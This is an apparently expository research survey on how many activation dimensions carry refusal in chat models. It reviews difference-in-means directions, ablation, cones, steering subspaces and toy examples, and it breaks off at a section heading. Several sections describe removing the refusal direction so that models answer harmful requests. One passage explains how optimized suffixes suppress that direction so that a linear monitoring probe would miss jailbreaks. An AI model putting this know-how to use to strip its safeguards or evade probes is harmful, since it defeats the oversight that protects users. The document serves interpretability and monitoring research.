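# Estimating how many dimensions refusal occupies in language models

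## Refusal as a direction in a model's activations

Chat models are language models trained further to respond to users' requests. They refuse some requests, mostly those their developers consider harmful, with phrases such as "I cannot help with that". A model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply, differ systematically between the requests it refuses and the requests it answers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that one direction in the space of these activations controls whether a chat model refuses. Later studies using other methods have reported anywhere from one direction to more than twenty.

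### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion adjustable parameters, has 32 layers; the 70-billion-parameter version has 80. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for the last word of a question can carry information about the first word. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network, then works on each token's list separately.

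Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds its result to what is already there:

activation at the next layer = activation at this layer + attention output + MLP output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Each token has its own stream, which after any layer equals the token's original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Later layers can read what earlier layers added, and it stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's stream into a probability for every possible next token.

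An activation is the contents of the residual stream at one layer and one token. It is a list of numbers, so it is also a vector, or a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Elhage and colleagues put that number in the hundreds for small models and in the tens of thousands for large ones. Nobody can picture such a space, but two dimensions are enough for most of what follows. Each prompt could be drawn as a dot on graph paper, with refused prompts mostly toward the upper right and answered prompts mostly toward the lower left. An arrow pointing from the answered prompts toward the refused ones marks a direction, regardless of the arrow's length. A dot's component in that direction is how far along it the dot lies. This is the dot product of the dot's vector and the arrow scaled to length 1, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the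 products.

The arrow on the graph paper runs diagonally, and there is no reason to expect directions in a real model to line up with the axes either. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for refusal as a direction rather than in one particular entry of the list.

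A set of directions defines a subspace, which contains all the points one can reach from the origin by adding multiples of those directions. One direction gives a line, two that do not lie on the same line give a plane, and *k* independent directions give a *k*-dimensional subspace. Models appear to use such subspaces. *Talking Heads* (2024) traced how two language models pass information between layers and found that they write it into low-dimensional subspaces, including a three-dimensional one in GPT-2.

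### How chat models learn to refuse

Language models are first trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model does not usually refuse requests, and may well continue a question with another question. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared models before and after the next stage, instruction tuning, and found that they almost never refused before it and reliably refused after it. The tuned models also refused harmless requests more often.

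Instruction tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model prompts paired with good replies and adjust its parameters to make each token of those replies more probable. To teach refusal, they include harmful requests paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work, reports that when these make up about 5% of the training pairs, the model often replies safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on a current open model from NVIDIA, describes a more elaborate mixture. The developers gathered unsafe prompts and common jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal), balanced them with safe prompts, and varied the kind of refusal by topic, so that the model responds to prompts about self-harm by referring the user to a suicide-prevention helpline. Many developers also use preference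 optimization, which trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one.

To study the effects of safety training, researchers usually read the activations at the last few tokens of the prompt. Chat software wraps each request in a fixed template, with markers that close the user's turn and open the model's. These closing template tokens come after the request, so they can gather information from all of it through attention, and the model computes the first word of its reply from the last of them. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran models on harmful requests while swapping in activations from harmless ones, either at the tokens of the request or at the template tokens. The swap at the template tokens did far more to make the models start complying. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal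 Separately* (2025) found that chat models refuse markedly less often when the closing template tokens are missing, and that activations at the last prompt token cluster according to whether the model is about to refuse. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found that safety training has changed models most at the start of the reply.

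### Finding, removing and adding a direction

The simplest way to find a direction is difference-in-means. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, records the activation at the same layer and token position each time, averages within each set and subtracts:

**r** = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

Suppose each activation had only two entries. Two harmful prompts give (10, 5) and (2, 7), with mean (6, 6). Two harmless prompts give (1, 3) and (5, 1), with mean (3, 2). Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives **r** = (3, 4). By Pythagoras, its length is 5, which is the distance between the means. Dividing **r** by its length gives the unit vector **u** = (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction but length 1.

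Directional ablation removes from an activation **x** its component along **u**:

**x**′ = **x** − (**u** · **x**) **u**

The harmful activation (10, 5) has a component of 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 along **u**. Ablation subtracts 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8) and leaves (4, −3). The component along **u** is now 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0, and the part of the activation perpendicular to **u** is unchanged. A subspace can also be ablated by choosing perpendicular unit vectors that span it and subtracting the component along each.

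Activation addition goes the other way and pushes the activation along the direction:

**x**′ = **x** + *a***r**

where the number *a* sets the strength. With *a* = 1, the harmless activation (1, 3) becomes (4, 7), and its component along **u** rises from 3 to 8. The rise of 5 is the length of **r**, so this step carries the average harmless activation exactly onto the average harmful one. These formulas have aged well. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) still computes its refusal directions by difference-in-means and removes them with the same projection.

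### The single-direction result of 2024

Arditi and colleagues first presented their idea in a blog post, *Refusal in LLMs Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They had learned little from trying to trace the individual parts of a model that produce refusal, so they turned to a simpler hypothesis that many kinds of harmful requests produce the same intermediate signal, a bottleneck, which triggers refusal. If so, erasing the signal should stop the model from refusing, and injecting it should make the model refuse even harmless requests.

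The paper that followed tested both predictions on 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, Arditi and colleagues compared 128 harmful instructions from public collections with 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer for each template token after the instruction. Llama-3 8B has five such tokens and 32 layers, which gives 160 candidate vectors.

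To choose among the candidate vectors, they tested each one on 32 further harmful and 32 further harmless instructions. Generating full replies for every vector would have taken too long, so they instead measured the log-odds that the reply opens with a token typical of refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They chose the vector whose ablation lowered these log-odds most on harmful instructions, provided that adding it made refusal more likely than not on harmless instructions and ablating it barely changed the model's predictions on them. They also excluded vectors from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might represent only the opening words of a refusal.

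Arditi and colleagues first tested whether the chosen direction is necessary for refusal. They ablated it at every layer and every token while each model responded to 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They scored every reply twice, once by searching for stock refusal phrases and once with Llama Guard 2, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Refusal fell steeply in all 13 models. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies with a refusal phrase dropped from 0.95 to 0.01, and the share classified as safe dropped from 0.97 to 0.15. With 100 prompts, the standard error of each share is at most 0.05, so chance does not explain these drops. The safe share fell less because a reply can avoid refusing and still contain nothing harmful. For example, one model that was asked for proof that the Earth is flat explained that it is round. The ablation barely affected Llama-3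 8B's ability to predict ordinary text, with its error rising from 2.348 to 2.362 on a standard measure.

To test whether the direction is sufficient to cause refusal, they added **r** at the layer it came from while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions. The models refused many of them. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The strength of the effect varied by model. On the validation prompts, adding the vector made a refusal opening almost certain in Gemma 7B, but in Llama-3 70B it brought the average only slightly above even odds.

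"Mediated by a single direction" means that in each of these models, removing one direction, specific to that model, largely stops it from refusing harmful requests, and adding that direction makes it refuse harmless ones. This claim covers only the direction's effects. Arditi and colleagues left open what the direction represents, which might be "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal. Their data give some reason to suspect this, because in the four pairs of base and chat models they examined, harmful prompts already produced activations along the chat model's refusal direction in the base model, which does not refuse. Safety training seems to have connected an existing distinction to a new behavior.

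The experiment could not count directions, because subtracting one average from another always gives a single vector. Suppose that prompts about fraud shift the activation by (4, 0) relative to harmless prompts and that equally many prompts about violence shift it by (0, 4). Difference-in-means then returns (2, 2), a direction along which neither group moves. Trying 160 candidates does not help, since the procedure keeps only the best one. The ablation test provides some evidence against a second route to refusal that is fully independent of the chosen direction. A model with such a route should have kept refusing after the ablation, and mostly the models did not. But refusal may depend on several directions in sequence, so that removing any one of them stops it, and then each would pass the same test. As a further argument, the blog post reported that the axis along which activations vary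 most separates harmful from harmless prompts by itself. This shows that one axis is enough to tell the two groups apart, but not that refusal uses no other. Arditi and colleagues rightly described the paper as "more of an existence proof". It showed that one direction is enough to switch refusal off and on in these models, but left open how many such directions there are.

### Why the number matters

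The number of dimensions matters for monitoring, which aims to detect misuse of a model while people are using it. One way to monitor is with a probe, a small classifier that adds little computation because its input is activations the model already computes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) informed probes that Google has deployed against cyberattack requests, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes linear probes as part of a defense against jailbreaks. A linear probe at one layer scores an activation by its component along a single learned direction. If harmful requests stand out along several directions, an attacker needs to suppress only the one the probe uses to evade it.

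Arditi and colleagues appended a string of apparent nonsense, optimized to defeat refusal, to 128 harmful requests. In Qwen 1.8B, the component along the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless requests, so a probe on that direction would not have flagged them. Yet *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that under some jailbreaks the model still represents the request as harmful along a separate direction. A detector using that direction in Qwen2 caught 75% of jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for a dedicated safety classifier. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) goes further, fitting up to 16 probes at one layer, each with its own boundary between good and bad.

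Low-dimensional refusal is a concern for safety training because, if one direction in a space of thousands of dimensions carries refusal, anyone with access to a model's internals has a single target to attack, even if the model behaves well in ordinary tests. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, asked whether a different kind of training would spread refusal more widely. They used three methods to train three base models to refuse: plain supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning about safety, and preference optimization. The resulting behavior differed greatly. On one set of harmful prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rate (the share of prompts it answered, according to a judge) was 65.5% before training, 34.3% after plain fine-tuning and 1.2% after preference optimization. The methods also produced refusal directions that pointed different ways. But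 no method achieved all three of the following: spreading refusal over many components, preserving general ability, and keeping refusal correctable through small edits.

The number of dimensions also matters for understanding what a model has learned. One direction would suggest that a request for malware and a request for a forged document produce the same internal signal. Several might mean separate mechanisms for separate kinds of refusal, or one mechanism with several stages. Recent evidence is mixed. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 sets of prompts, which included harmful requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and requests too vague to answer. The directions differed clearly, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular, but adding any of them raised refusal in nearly the same way. The choice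 of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal. The count could therefore be eleven or one, depending on whether it is based on distinct directions or on distinct effects on how often the model refuses.

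## What "the number of dimensions" can mean

Studies that report how many dimensions refusal has do not all measure the same thing. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists five quantities that are called a concept's dimension, and work on refusal has added more. Six matter here: the rank of a set of refusal directions, the effective rank of the differences between harmful and harmless activations, the smallest edit that hides the harmful/harmless label from a classifier, the smallest subspace that controls refusal, the dimension of a refusal cone, and the number of directions that act independently.

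Ranks and label-hiding edits are representational, meaning they describe where the activations hold information that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Controlling subspaces, cones and independent directions are causal, because researchers find them by changing activations and checking whether the model refuses. The two approaches can give very different numbers of dimensions, even for one very simple model.

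### A toy model with a known rule

A hypothetical model has activations with three coordinates. Harmless prompts average (0, 0, 0). Harmful prompts are split equally between fraud prompts, which average (4, 3, 0), and violence prompts, which average (4, −3, 0). Within each group, prompts vary only along coordinate 3, with a standard deviation of 6, perhaps because they differ in length. The model refuses when coordinate 1 exceeds 2.

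So the model refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one. Coordinate 2 distinguishes fraud from violence, but neither it nor coordinate 3 affects whether the model refuses.

The harmful prompts together average (4, 0, 0), so difference-in-means gives **r** = (4, 0, 0), which points along axis 1. Ablating this direction sets coordinate 1 to zero, and the model answers every prompt. Adding **r** to a harmless prompt raises coordinate 1 to 4, and the model refuses. The direction passes both tests that Arditi and colleagues applied to real models.

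### The rank of a set of directions

Suppose a researcher computes one direction per group instead. The results are (4, 3, 0) and (4, −3, 0), each of length 5. Their cosine, the dot product divided by the product of their lengths, is (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28, an angle of about 74 degrees. Neither is a multiple of the other, so the set has rank 2.

Ablating only the fraud direction moves the average fraud prompt to (0, 0, 0), and the model answers it. The average violence prompt has a component of 1.4 along that direction, so it moves to (2.88, −3.84, 0). Its coordinate 1 is still above 2, and the model still refuses. The two directions behave differently under ablation, but adding either one to a harmless prompt raises coordinate 1 by 4.

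The 11 directions of Joad and colleagues had much the same effect when added, but they too differed when ablated. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating any single category's direction stopped at most 14.1% of the model's refusals of harmful prompts, while ablating one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 81.1%. The contrast was weaker in Qwen-7B, where the best single category reached 73.5% and the mixture 87.1%. In the toy model, ablating the pooled direction works better because averaging cancels the differences between groups and leaves the component they share, which is the only one that affects the model's output. Something similar may be happening in Gemma.

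The rank describes the model's representations, and the number of directions that control refusal can be larger or smaller than the rank. In practice, the rank also tends to equal the number of groups the researcher chose. For example, a third harmful group in the toy model might have a true average of (4, 0, 0), which lies in the same plane as the other two. With 36 prompts in the group, its measured average will typically be off by about 6/√36 = 1 along axis 3. If the measured average is (4, 0, 1), it lies outside the plane, and sampling error alone has raised the rank to 3.

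A wide angle between two directions is also weak evidence that refusal needs more than one direction. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) describes an effective intervention that ends far from the difference-in-means direction, in a model whose activations have 3,584 entries. The paper does not draw that conclusion, because two unrelated directions in so large a space are usually nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically around 1/√3584, or 0.017.

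### The effective rank of activation differences

A researcher can also analyze each harmful prompt separately, without grouping them. Subtracting the harmless average from each prompt gives a contrast matrix whose rows have the form (4, 3, *z*) or (4, −3, *z*), where *z* is the prompt's position on axis 3. An effective rank summarizes how many directions these rows spread over, giving less weight to directions with little spread.

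Principal component analysis first centers the matrix by subtracting the average row. In the toy model this leaves a variance of 0 along axis 1, 9 along axis 2 and 36 along axis 3. The irrelevant axis 3 therefore becomes the first principal component. Axis 1, the only one that affects refusal, drops out because all harmful prompts have the same value there and centering subtracts it.

Without centering, the mean squares along the three axes are 16, 9 and 36, so the stable rank is (16 + 9 + 36)/36 = 61/36, or about 1.7. Axis 1 now contributes, but most of the total still comes from axis 3, so this value is not a compromise between one controlling direction and two groups. If the standard deviation along axis 3 were 60 instead of 6, the stable rank would fall to 1.007. If there were ten irrelevant axes like axis 3 instead of one, it would rise to 10.7. Subtracting a randomly paired harmless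 prompt from each harmful one, instead of the harmless average, doubles the variance along axis 3 and gives 1.3. The model refuses exactly the same prompts in all these cases. Effective rank therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of directions that control refusal.

### The smallest edit that hides the label

Jin and colleagues define two more representational quantities. The *sufficient linear dimension* is the smallest number of linear coordinates that together contain all the information an activation carries about a label. Formally, for an activation **x** and a label *y*, it is the smallest *r* for which *y* is independent of **x** given **x***B*, for some matrix *B* with *r* columns. In the toy model it is 1, because coordinate 1 alone perfectly separates harmful from harmless.

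The *linear guarding rank* is the smallest rank of a linear edit that hides the label. The label counts as hidden when no classifier from a declared class can do better than a set baseline, such as guessing without using the activation. The rank therefore depends on which class of classifiers is declared.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that the label is hidden from linear classifiers if and only if all classes have the same mean. Equal means are enough to hide it because a linear classifier's average score on a class depends only on that class's mean. For any convex measure of error, the classifier therefore cannot do better on the real data than it would if every point sat at its class mean. If the means coincide, all the points would then be identical, and the classifier could only guess. In the toy model, removing axis 1 brings both means to (0, 0, 0), so the linear guarding rank is 1.

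A nonlinear classifier could still square coordinate 2, which gives 9 for every harmful prompt and 0 for every harmless one. Hiding the label from all classifiers therefore requires removing axis 2 as well, for a rank of 2, even though one coordinate is enough to read the label.

The linear version is seriously limited as a measure of refusal because its result depends on the number of labels. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that LEACE removes at most one direction when the label has two values (after a rescaling that equalizes the variance in all directions). As with difference-in-means, the single direction results from having two classes and is not a discovery about refusal. With three labels (harmless, fraud and violence), the toy model's linear guarding rank becomes 2, although the model has not changed.

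Small samples can also make refusal appear to occupy more dimensions than it does. Jin and colleagues generated 1,024-dimensional data in which a single coordinate determined the label. They estimated the difference between the class means from a sample, removed it, and trained a new classifier on the edited data. When the estimate came from 100 examples, the new classifier scored 0.881 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect; with 8,000 examples it scored 0.572. Refusal studies often use about a hundred prompts per class, so if a classifier can still predict the label after an edit, the reason may be a badly estimated direction rather than a second one. The same problem can inflate the iterative erasure count, which reached 22 for a model instructed to refuse in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026). Jin and colleagues also prove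 that re-mixing the coordinates can change this count even when no information is lost.

Guarding against all classifiers gives a causal bound. If the edited activations contain no information about the label, and the edit covers every token that later layers read, those layers cannot treat harmful and harmless prompts differently. The rank of the edit is therefore an upper bound on how many directions one must remove to prevent different treatment. Guarding only against linear classifiers gives no such bound, because later layers are not linear. For example, a model that refused whenever the square of coordinate 2 exceeded 4 would still refuse after an edit removed axis 1.

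Even then, the bound applies to harmfulness rather than refusal, which has a separate direction. *HARC* (2026) finds that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

### Information a model holds and information it uses

The representational and causal numbers of dimensions can differ because a model can hold information that it does not use. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested this by erasing a property from a language model's activations and measuring the effect on its predictions. A probe's success at reading a property poorly predicted whether the model relied on it.

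*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows how the reverse inference can also fail. Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as parity, tracking whether the number of ones so far in a string is odd or even. Ablating a probe's direction from one network and then training a new probe took the accuracy from 0.987 to 0.988, so the ablation had erased nothing. Jiang explains this with a label *y* that the model writes twice, as (*y*, *y*). If the first probe uses the first coordinate, ablating its direction leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read the second. The ablation makes performance collapse only if the model uses the first copy, but the label remains available either way. The two copies occupy only one dimension, because all the activations lie along (1, 1), and removing that direction would have erased both.

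Jiang then removed probe directions one by one until new probes failed. This made most of the networks much worse at the task. In one training run, though, removing 23 directions at one layer lowered a new probe's score to 0.514, where chance is 0.5, without hurting the network's performance, so the network didn't need any of those directions for the task.

The same gap is smaller for refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares two probes, one fitted before the model rescales its final activations and one fitted after. The probes were equally accurate, but pushing activations along one probe's direction had half the causal effect of pushing them along the other's.

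Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, define a causal dimension without using labels. They consider how much a small change to the activation in each direction would alter the model's next-token scores, average this over many texts, and take the effective rank of the resulting matrix, so directions that don't affect the output add nothing. If the toy model's refusal score rose smoothly with coordinate 1 instead of jumping at a threshold, its causal dimension would be 1, because axes 2 and 3 have no effect.

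Their measurements on Gemma-2-2B used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of features. Increasing the set from about 16,000 features to about a million multiplied the number of active features by 15.6, but the number with an appreciable effect on the output by only 4.35. The estimate of the dimension is much less certain. The best fit was about 1,990 out of a possible 2,304, with an interval from 545 to 5,130, and a participation ratio computed from the same measurements was about 280. These figures cover every effect on ordinary text, so they set no useful limit on how many dimensions refusal occupies.

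### The smallest subspace that controls refusal

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) ask how few directions are enough to control refusal. They score a subspace by the share of replies that show the intended change and remain coherent. They call refusal *t*-dimensionally steerable if the score rises as the subspace grows to *t* dimensions and then levels off, both when they add the directions to induce refusal and when they ablate them to suppress it. The toy model's steering dimensionality is 1.

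Whether a study finds that number depends on how it builds its subspaces. Wang and colleagues use three methods, and each gives a different answer in the toy model. Clustering with a single cluster returns the average difference, which is axis 1, so one dimension is enough. Singular value decomposition, which does not center the data, returns axis 3 first and axis 1 second, so control requires two dimensions. Principal component analysis returns axis 3 and then axis 2, so even two dimensions give no control. A subspace that works therefore proves an upper bound, but one that fails does not prove a lower bound, because a smaller subspace that the method never proposed might have worked.

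The count can also depend on whether directions must pass both tests. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports adding each of five ranked directions to Qwen 3 8B on harmless prompts. The second made the model refuse some prompts but soon reduced its output to garbage, the third and fourth did little, and the fifth never caused a refusal. The paper leaves open whether these results reflect the shape of the refusal subspace or a mistake in the implementation. If they reflect its shape, a subspace found by suppressing refusal can contain directions that do not induce it, and the two tests would give different counts.

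### Cones and independent directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead count the dimensions of a region in which every direction controls refusal by itself. Adding more of such a direction must make refusal more likely, and ablating it must make the model answer harmful prompts without disturbing its replies to harmless ones. The region is a cone, made of all non-negative combinations of *N* perpendicular basis vectors, and *N* is its dimension. They found cones of up to five dimensions.

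The toy model shows how a cone can arise from a one-coordinate rule. Ablating (3, 1, 0) leaves fraud prompts with −0.5 on coordinate 1 and violence prompts with 1.3. Both values are below the threshold of 2, so the model answers all of these prompts. By symmetry, ablating (3, −1, 0) also works, and so does ablating any direction in between. A direction doesn't have to match axis 1 to work, because ablation only has to bring coordinate 1 below the threshold, not to zero.

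Wollschläger and colleagues require perpendicular basis vectors partly to avoid counting near-duplicates like these, and with a threshold of 2 the toy model has no two-dimensional cone in their sense. If the threshold is 3.6, however, it does have one. Ablating (1, 1, 0) leaves the two groups at 0.5 and 3.5, and ablating the perpendicular direction (1, −1, 0) does the same with the groups swapped. Either ablation puts both groups below the threshold, as does ablating any direction between the two. The cone therefore has two dimensions, even though the model still reads only coordinate 1. The dimension of a cone that someone has found is a lower bound on the dimension of the largest cone, but not on the number of directions the model reads.

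Perpendicular directions need not act independently either, since later layers can mix them. If a later layer copied coordinate 1 into coordinate 2, removing coordinate 1 before that layer would change both. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated either the difference-in-means direction or a refusal direction perpendicular to it in Gemma 2 2B, the other weakened in later layers. They therefore define two directions as *representationally independent* if ablating either one does not change the cosine between the activations and the other direction at any layer they examine.

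Finding several directions that pass this test and control refusal gives a lower bound on how many such directions exist. It is less clear whether each direction corresponds to a separate mechanism. In the toy model with the higher threshold, ablating (1, 1, 0) leaves the component along (1, −1, 0) unchanged, yet ablating either direction works only by lowering coordinate 1. Wollschläger and colleagues take it as evidence of distinct mechanisms that ablating several independent directions together suppresses more refusal than ablating one. But a single threshold would produce the same result if each ablation lowered the same quantity further. Wollschläger and colleagues also acknowledge that they optimized all their directions toward the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

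### Which question each number answers

Every value below is correct for the toy model with its original threshold of 2.

| Quantity | Question it answers | Value | What a measurement bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of the group directions | In how many independent directions do the chosen groups shift the activations? | 2 | Nothing about control |
| Stable rank, uncentered | How widely do the differences between prompts spread? | About 1.7 | Nothing about control |
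| Guarding rank, linear classifiers | How many directions hide the label from every linear classifier? | 1 | Nothing about control; never above 1 for a two-way label |
| Guarding rank, all classifiers | How many directions hide the label completely? | 2 | Upper bound on the removals needed to make the model treat both classes alike |
| Steering dimensionality | How few directions switch refusal on and off? | 1 | Upper bound, when a subspace works |
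| Cone dimension | How large is the region in which every direction controls refusal? | 1 | Lower bound on the largest cone |
| Independent directions | How many directions control refusal without disturbing one another? | 1 | Lower bound on such directions, though not on mechanisms |

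## Difference-in-means directions from separate groups of prompts

Difference-in-means returns one vector per comparison, so the simplest way to look for several refusal directions is to make several comparisons. A researcher sorts the harmful prompts into *k* groups, subtracts the average activation on harmless prompts from each group's average, and scales each resulting direction to length 1. The researcher then computes the cosine between every pair of directions and estimates refusal's dimension from the resulting *k*-by-*k* matrix.

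### Reading a count from the cosines

The eigenvalues of the cosine matrix show how the directions spread over perpendicular axes. Each eigenvalue is the sum, over all *k* directions, of the squared component along one axis, and the eigenvalues add up to *k*. If all the directions coincide, one eigenvalue equals *k* and the others are 0. If they are all perpendicular, every eigenvalue is 1. The rank of the matrix is the number of eigenvalues above 0.

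Five directions from Llama-2 7B, one for each of five kinds of harm, make a good example. Each comes from 20 harmful prompts about its subject and 20 harmless ones. Their published cosines are:

| | Weapons | Cybercrime | Self-harm | Privacy | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Cybercrime | 0.63 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Self-harm | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
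| Privacy | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Fraud | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 1 |

The eigenvalues are 3.02, 1.12, 0.37, 0.29 and 0.20. None is zero, so the five directions are independent and the rank is 5. But the first axis, which all five directions lean toward, accounts for 60% of the total. The second, which separates weapons and cybercrime from the other three subjects, accounts for another 22%. The participation ratio, the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares, is 25/10.66, or about 2.3. Counting the axes needed to reach 90% of the total gives 3.

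Centering the same five unit vectors for principal component analysis removes most of the axis they share. The first component then accounts for 57% of the remaining variance. It separates weapons and cybercrime from the other three subjects, so it does not represent a common core of refusal.

None of these counts can exceed 5, because five vectors span at most five dimensions. If refusal had 20 dimensions, this experiment could have found at most five of them. The participation ratio also depends on how many groups the researcher draws from each area. Two perpendicular directions have a participation ratio of 2. Adding a third group whose direction duplicates the first gives eigenvalues of 2, 1 and 0 and lowers the ratio to 9/5 = 1.8, although the directions still span the same plane.

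### Groups from labels and groups from clusters

Most researchers group prompts by benchmark labels, but an algorithm can instead cluster them by similarity. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* includes a version that clusters harmful prompts by topic and computes a difference-in-means vector for each cluster. If a researcher then keeps only the vectors least aligned with one another, perhaps to avoid near-duplicates, the selection itself raises the estimated number of dimensions.

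With a single cluster, the method reduces to ordinary difference-in-means. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (Piras, Mura et al., 2025) proves this for self-organizing maps, a clustering method that places a grid of points among the data. At each step, the algorithm picks an activation at random and moves the nearest point part of the way toward it. The point's neighbors on the grid also move, but less. If the map has only one point, that point moves at every step. It approaches the average of the data and then stays close to it, and smaller steps keep it closer. If the steps shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each activation is picked once, the point ends exactly at the average. With the two harmful activations (10, 5) and (2, 7) from the first example, the point moves to (10, 5) and then halfway to (2, 7), ending at (6, 6). Subtracting the harmless mean (3, 2) gives (3, 4), the same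 **r** as before.

With more than one cluster, clustering divides the prompts along whatever varies most in their activations, which may be unrelated to refusal. In the toy model, harmful prompts vary most along axis 3. If their positions on that axis follow a normal distribution, the best division into two clusters separates long prompts from short ones instead of fraud from violence. The cluster averages are then about (4, 0, 4.8) and (4, 0, −4.8), and the cosine between the two directions is −0.18, compared with 0.28 when grouping by label. Both pairs of directions have rank 2, and adding any of the four directions to a harmless prompt raises coordinate 1 by 4.

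### What the shared harmless average adds

Every direction in the set usually starts from the same harmless average, so anything that distinguishes the harmless prompts from all the harmful groups enters every direction. Suppose that each group's average lies at a common displacement **c** from the harmless average, plus an offset of its own. If the offsets all have length *e* and are perpendicular to **c** and to one another, the cosine between any two directions is

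|**c**|² / (|**c**|² + *e*²)

A cosine of 0.5 then means that the common part is as long as the individual part. But the common part can reflect something other than refusal. If the toy model's harmless prompts were much shorter than the harmful ones and averaged (0, 0, −12), the fraud and violence directions would become (4, 3, 12) and (4, −3, 12). Their cosine would rise from 0.28 to 0.89 and the participation ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.1, even though the model would still refuse the same prompts. Poorly matched harmless prompts can therefore make refusal look more one-dimensional than it is.

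In an appendix, Joad and colleagues show how much the choice of prompts matters. Their usual direction is the average over harmful prompts that Gemma-2-9B refused minus the average over harmless prompts that it answered. They also computed a direction from harmless prompts alone, taking the average over those the model wrongly refused minus the average over those it answered. The cosine between the two directions was only about 0.10. The usual direction therefore largely captures the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and comparatively little of the difference between refusing and answering.

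### Eleven kinds of refusal

The 11 groups in the main experiment came from four public test sets. Six groups contained unsafe or policy-violating requests, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two contained requests beyond the model's abilities, including questions that treat it as a person with a body. Two contained requests that were incomplete or impossible to settle, and the last came from XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones worded to look unsafe. For each group, Joad and colleagues averaged the model's activations separately over 32 prompts it should decline and 32 harmless ones. The XSTest group used XSTest's own harmless prompts, and the other groups shared one pool. They ran the interventions on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

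Typical cosines in Gemma were 0.4 to 0.6, and the average over all 55 pairs was 0.55. The highest was 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes, and the lowest was −0.06, between XSTest and incomplete requests. The lowest value may be partly due to XSTest's separate harmless prompts. The directions form two clusters. The average cosine is 0.71 among the seven directions for unsafe content, which include XSTest, 0.64 among the other four, and 0.42 between clusters. The participation ratio of the whole matrix is about 2.4, although all 11 directions are distinct. The large differences in Gemma are mostly between reasons for refusing, and types of harm differ less. This fits the finding in *llms encode harmfulness and refusal separately* that refusal directions stay fairly consistent across risk categories.

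The groups might also differ in subject matter, so the directions could reflect topics instead of kinds of refusal. To check, Joad and colleagues had a language model label the topic of every prompt without telling it which group the prompt came from. Each group covered many topics, and politics and law appeared in all 11. They also rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite another kind of refusal, and recomputed the directions. Directions from safety prompts rewritten as capability requests raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of the other five rewrites, three moved the count as expected, but only by 4 to 7 responses, which chance could explain, and two did not move it as expected. Topic alone is an unlikely explanation for the cosines, but only one of the six tests provides clear evidence that the directions reflect the kind of refusal.

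### How eleven directions can act as one control

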